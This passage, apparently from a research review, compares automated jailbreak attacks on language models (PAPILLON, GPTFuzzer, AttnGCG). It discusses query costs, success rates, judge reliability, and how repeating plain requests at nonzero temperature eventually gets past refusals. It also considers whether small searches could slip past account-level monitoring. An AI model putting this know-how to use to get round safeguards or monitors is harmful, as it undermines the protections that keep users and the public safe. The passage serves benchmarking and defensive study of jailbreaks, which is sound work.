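Few prompts transfer to GPT-4, so a tester who wants a high success rate there has to run most of the search on GPT-4 itself. At the paper's reported rates, that takes about 42 queries on average for each harmful request. Each prompt puts the same request in a different story. A single prompt might look harmless to a filter, but a system that reviewed the whole account could notice the repeated request. Gong and colleagues did not test this kind of monitoring, and they count only the queries, not any warnings or account bans that might follow.

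Other research suggests that monitoring could help. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that a different automated attack set off so many classifier warnings that many real services would ban the account. But that attack needed about 660,000 queries, and PAPILLON's much smaller search would be harder to spot.

Bans may not stop a determined attacker either. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI considers them weak for now because replacement accounts are cheap, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would raise the cost of each new account without making users prove their identity.

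## The independent comparison of 2026 and what success rates measure

The evidence that PAPILLON outperforms GPTFuzzer comes from PAPILLON's own developers. An independent study, *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, found the opposite. Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers, of Santa Catarina State University in Brazil, compared the two fuzzers with each other and with AttnGCG, a version of GCG that also tries to increase the target's attention to the added characters. They presented the study in an undergraduate research workshop at SBSeg 2026, a Brazilian cybersecurity symposium.

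### The test and its results

The target was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open Meta model from a newer family than Llama-2. The team randomly drew 18 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with three from each of six categories such as cybercrime and misinformation. Each attack had up to 500 attempts per request, five times the budget in the main PAPILLON tests. Both fuzzers used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the mutator. The team used Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's safety classifier, to judge all three attacks.

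| Attack | Successful requests | Queries to the target | Running time | Helper-model cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 15 of 18 (83%) | 9,000 | 3 h 9 min | $0.47 | $0.03 |
| PAPILLON | 4 of 18 (22%) | 6,600 | 5 h 47 min | $2.70 | $0.68 |
| AttnGCG | 1 of 18 (6%) | – | 6 h 26 min | none | – |

By these figures, a success with PAPILLON cost more than 20 times as much as one with GPTFuzzer. But the costs cover only calls to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which PAPILLON also uses for judging. The team ran the target on its own server, so queries to the target cost nothing extra.

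On a commercial service that charges by the token, the gap would probably be smaller, because GPTFuzzer's prompts are long. If they averaged 534 tokens, as in the PAPILLON paper's cost estimate, its 9,000 queries would send about 4.8 million tokens to the target, or roughly 320,000 per success. PAPILLON's 6,600 queries, at 200 tokens each, would send about 1.3 million, or roughly 330,000 per success. GPTFuzzer's figure might also be lower if it had stopped querying the target after its first success on each request, as PAPILLON did.

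### Why PAPILLON did worse

Martignago and colleagues first cite the target model, which they describe as more robustly aligned than the older models in the PAPILLON paper. This may help explain PAPILLON's low success rate, but a more resistant model should also have been harder for GPTFuzzer to jailbreak. Gong and colleagues had also reported a 64% success rate on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an even newer model. That model is much larger, though, and the effect of size is hard to predict. PAPILLON succeeded on every request to Llama-2-70B but on only 58% of requests to the 7B version.

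Their second explanation is that GPTFuzzer began with 25 handwritten templates, some of which may already have worked on Llama 3.1, while PAPILLON began with none. The study doesn't report how well those templates worked unaltered, so we can't tell how much they contributed to the result.

Other research gives this explanation mixed support. In *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025), GPTFuzzer attacked Llama-2-7B once starting with its original 77 templates and once with 48 from its own successful attacks. It performed better and more efficiently with the 48, so the starting pool does matter. But Chen and colleagues, using a different judge, found that GPTFuzzer succeeded on only 3% of requests to Llama 3 8B within 25 queries. If the standard templates worked well on that family of models, GPTFuzzer should have succeeded more often, even with so few queries.

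PAPILLON's design probably made its slow start worse. The expand operator, which had helped so much on GPT-4, had few templates to adapt because there had been only a handful of successes. The small test set would have made this worse, since 18 requests offer fewer chances to find the first few working templates than the 50 that Gong and colleagues seem to have used.

The difference in helper-model calls has a clearer cause. GPTFuzzer writes one template per round and tries it on all 18 requests, so 500 rounds needed 500 new templates. PAPILLON writes a separate template for each request and made 9,033 calls to the mutator. (The study also lists a total of 1,709 helper-model calls for GPTFuzzer, without explaining why this is higher than 500.) GPTFuzzer's advantage therefore depends on the number of requests. With only one request, it would need about as many mutator calls per attempt as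 PAPILLON.

PAPILLON's mutator also sometimes refused to write a template, which used up part of the budget. The researchers tried GPT-4o-mini instead, but it refused much more often, so they kept GPT-3.5 Turbo. They don't say how many attempts they lost to refusals. Refusals are a particular risk for PAPILLON because its mutator is given the harmful request, whereas GPTFuzzer's mutator works on templates with an empty slot.

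### Whether the comparison was fair

GPTFuzzer succeeded on 11 more requests than PAPILLON, and the choice of requests is unlikely to explain the gap. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 61% to 94% for GPTFuzzer and 9% to 45% for PAPILLON. Martignago and colleagues caution that a single extra success or failure could change the ranking, but it would not change the order of these two fuzzers.

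A bigger concern is that GPTFuzzer could submit more replies than PAPILLON to the common judge, Llama Guard. GPTFuzzer could submit every reply that its own classifier had marked as a success, up to 500 per request, and Llama Guard had to confirm only one. PAPILLON could submit only its best-scoring reply. It also stopped working on a request as soon as its own judge marked a reply as a success, so if Llama Guard then marked that reply as a failure, the whole request counted as a failure even if most of the budget was left.

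The query total suggests that PAPILLON's judge accepted at least one reply that Llama Guard did not confirm. If every failed search used all 500 queries, a total of 6,600 allows for at most 13 failed searches. PAPILLON's judge would then have accepted replies to at least five requests, but Llama Guard confirmed only four. However, the total could also be low because some attempts were lost to mutator refusals.

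Submitting many replies also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake in the attack's favour. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, illustrate this with a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies. If its errors are independent, an attack that submits 50 replies per request could appear to succeed on about 39.5% of requests even if it never worked. GPTFuzzer's replies had to pass two classifiers, which makes such errors less likely, but both could make the same mistake.

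One such mistake would be to accept a harmful reply that doesn't answer the request. PAPILLON's own judge is designed to check relevance, unlike GPTFuzzer's classifier and Llama Guard, so PAPILLON had to meet a stricter standard before it could submit anything. Martignago and colleagues didn't compare Llama Guard's verdicts with human judgements, and they list checks of both harmfulness and relevance as future work.

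It isn't clear how much of the 11-request gap these differences explain. The team has released the replies and Llama Guard's verdicts, so other researchers could rescore the results using one reply per request for each attack. Until someone does, the study is better evidence that PAPILLON performed poorly against this target than that GPTFuzzer is almost four times as effective.

### What repetition achieves without a jailbreak

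Neither the PAPILLON paper nor the 2026 comparison reports what happens when a tester repeats the plain request. This matters because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At zero, a model should give much the same reply every time, but at higher settings it may refuse a request and then answer it on a later try.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat by sending each of 50 AdvBench requests 100 times, unchanged. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. The model answered none of the requests when they sent each one once, but with 100 tries it answered 50% at least once, according to the strictest of their three judges.

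That judge was another language model, Qwen3-30B, following the instructions of a scoring system called StrongREJECT. The score is

$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the reply is a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the reply is. A request counted as answered if its best reply scored above 0.5. Ratings of 4 and 3 give 0.625, which is enough, but two ratings of 3 fall just short because they give exactly 0.5.

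The success rate in the same experiment was much higher with the other two judges, at 80% with a fine-tuned classifier and 100% with a simple check for refusal phrases. The check produced 100% because every request got at least one reply without such a phrase, even if the reply was incoherent. One of the researchers read through the replies and estimated the rate at about 42%. This review was informal and based on personal judgement, but it suggests that the 50% figure is not far off.

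A simple formula describes the effect of repetition. If each try has an independent probability $p$ of success, the probability that all $K$ tries fail is $(1-p)^K$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

In Nguyen and colleagues' example, $p$ is 1%, and the chance of success is about 60% with 90 attempts and 98% with 400. With the 500 attempts allowed in the Brazilian study, it would be over 99%.

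The same formula shows how a model can refuse every request in one round and still answer half of them within 100 tries. If every request had the same chance of success, a 50% success rate after 100 tries would mean a chance of about 0.7% per try. The model would then refuse all 50 requests in a single round about 71% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real requests differ in difficulty, and the formula doesn't describe attacks that learn from earlier attempts.

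### What this means for PAPILLON's results

PAPILLON's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat was 58%, also with 100 queries per request. If Gong and colleagues used 50 requests, that is 29 successes, four more than Nguyen and colleagues got by repeating plain requests. Most of PAPILLON's success on this model may therefore have come from the number of tries and not from its templates.

The two figures are not directly comparable, though. Gong and colleagues used GPT-4 for the final assessment, not Qwen3-30B. They also don't state the target's temperature. If it was zero, repeating a plain request would have achieved little or nothing, and PAPILLON's templates would account for nearly all of the success.

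Other results in the PAPILLON paper suggest that repetition alone would have scored below 50% in that set-up. With the same budget and target, PAIR succeeded on 18% of requests and PAPILLON with just its role-play operator succeeded on 24%, even though both had many chances to succeed by luck. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Llama-2 may be more likely to refuse a request inside a suspicious story than the same request on its own.

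A proper test would involve sending the unaltered requests to the same model, with the same settings, judge and number of tries as the attack. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting this baseline alongside the result for a single plain request. The difference in success rate between the attack and the repeated baseline would show what the attack adds beyond extra tries.

The missing baseline matters more for weakly protected models than for GPT-4. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Vicuna-7B answered 24% of the plain requests on the first try, which makes PAPILLON's 100% on that model less impressive. On GPT-4, PAPILLON was far ahead of three other attacks with the same budget, so luck over many tries is unlikely to account for most of its success.

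The Brazilian comparison needs the same baseline. Martignago and colleagues also ran the target with Ollama for both fuzzers, and they don't report its temperature. If they left it at the default, the replies varied by chance, and some of the successes over 500 attempts might have occurred without any template.

### How judges and budgets change rankings

Nguyen and colleagues also compared eight attacks on three small open models. They didn't test PAPILLON or GPTFuzzer, but their results show how easily a ranking can change.

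One attack translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Of the eight attacks, it had the highest average success rate under the check for refusal phrases (96%) and the lowest under the Qwen3 judge (2.7%). On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal but didn't answer the request.

The number of tries each attack was allowed also mattered. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat DeepInception, which uses nested fictional scenes, by 64% to 32%. The rewriting attack had five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception had one try. When the researchers gave DeepInception five tries and the rewriting attack a single search, DeepInception won by 66% to 16%. Cutting the rewriting attack to one search changed how it searched as well as how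 many replies it could collect, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

These results come from single runs on 50 requests, and the researchers didn't validate the Qwen3 judge against independent human labels, but a drop from 96% to 2.7% is far too large to be noise. The PAPILLON paper and the Brazilian study used different judges, budgets, targets and requests, so their opposite rankings don't necessarily mean either team made a mistake.

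### How well published success rates hold up

Published success rates can be fairly reliable when other researchers keep the original settings. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents read a jailbreak paper, write code for the attack and check the code against the paper. They used it to reproduce 30 attacks, matching each paper's dataset, target and judge as closely as they could. The new success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average. The largest differences were a drop of 16 points and a rise of 20.

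PAPILLON and GPTFuzzer are not among the 30, so the study doesn't confirm the results for either. The average may also make published rates look slightly more reliable than they are. When a reproduced attack fell more than 10 points short of its published rate, the system made an extra attempt to repair the code, but it made no such attempt when an attack exceeded its published rate.

In their reproductions of PAPILLON's rivals, Fang and colleagues measured a success rate of 64% for PAIR on GPT-4, close to the 62% in the paper they were reproducing, and 86% for TAP on GPT-4o. Both rates are far above the PAPILLON paper's figures for these attacks on GPT-4, which adds to the doubts about how well Gong and colleagues ran the attacks.

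In a talk at the ICML conference in 2026, Fang and colleagues called the success rate a "bundled measurement" that depends on the dataset, model, judge and test procedure. They then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and the same judge, and the best type of attack still varied with the target. On GPT-4, attacks that use the target's replies to improve their prompts had an average success rate of 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for attacks that try many independent variations. On GPT-5.1, the first type averaged 26.8% and the second 50.9%.
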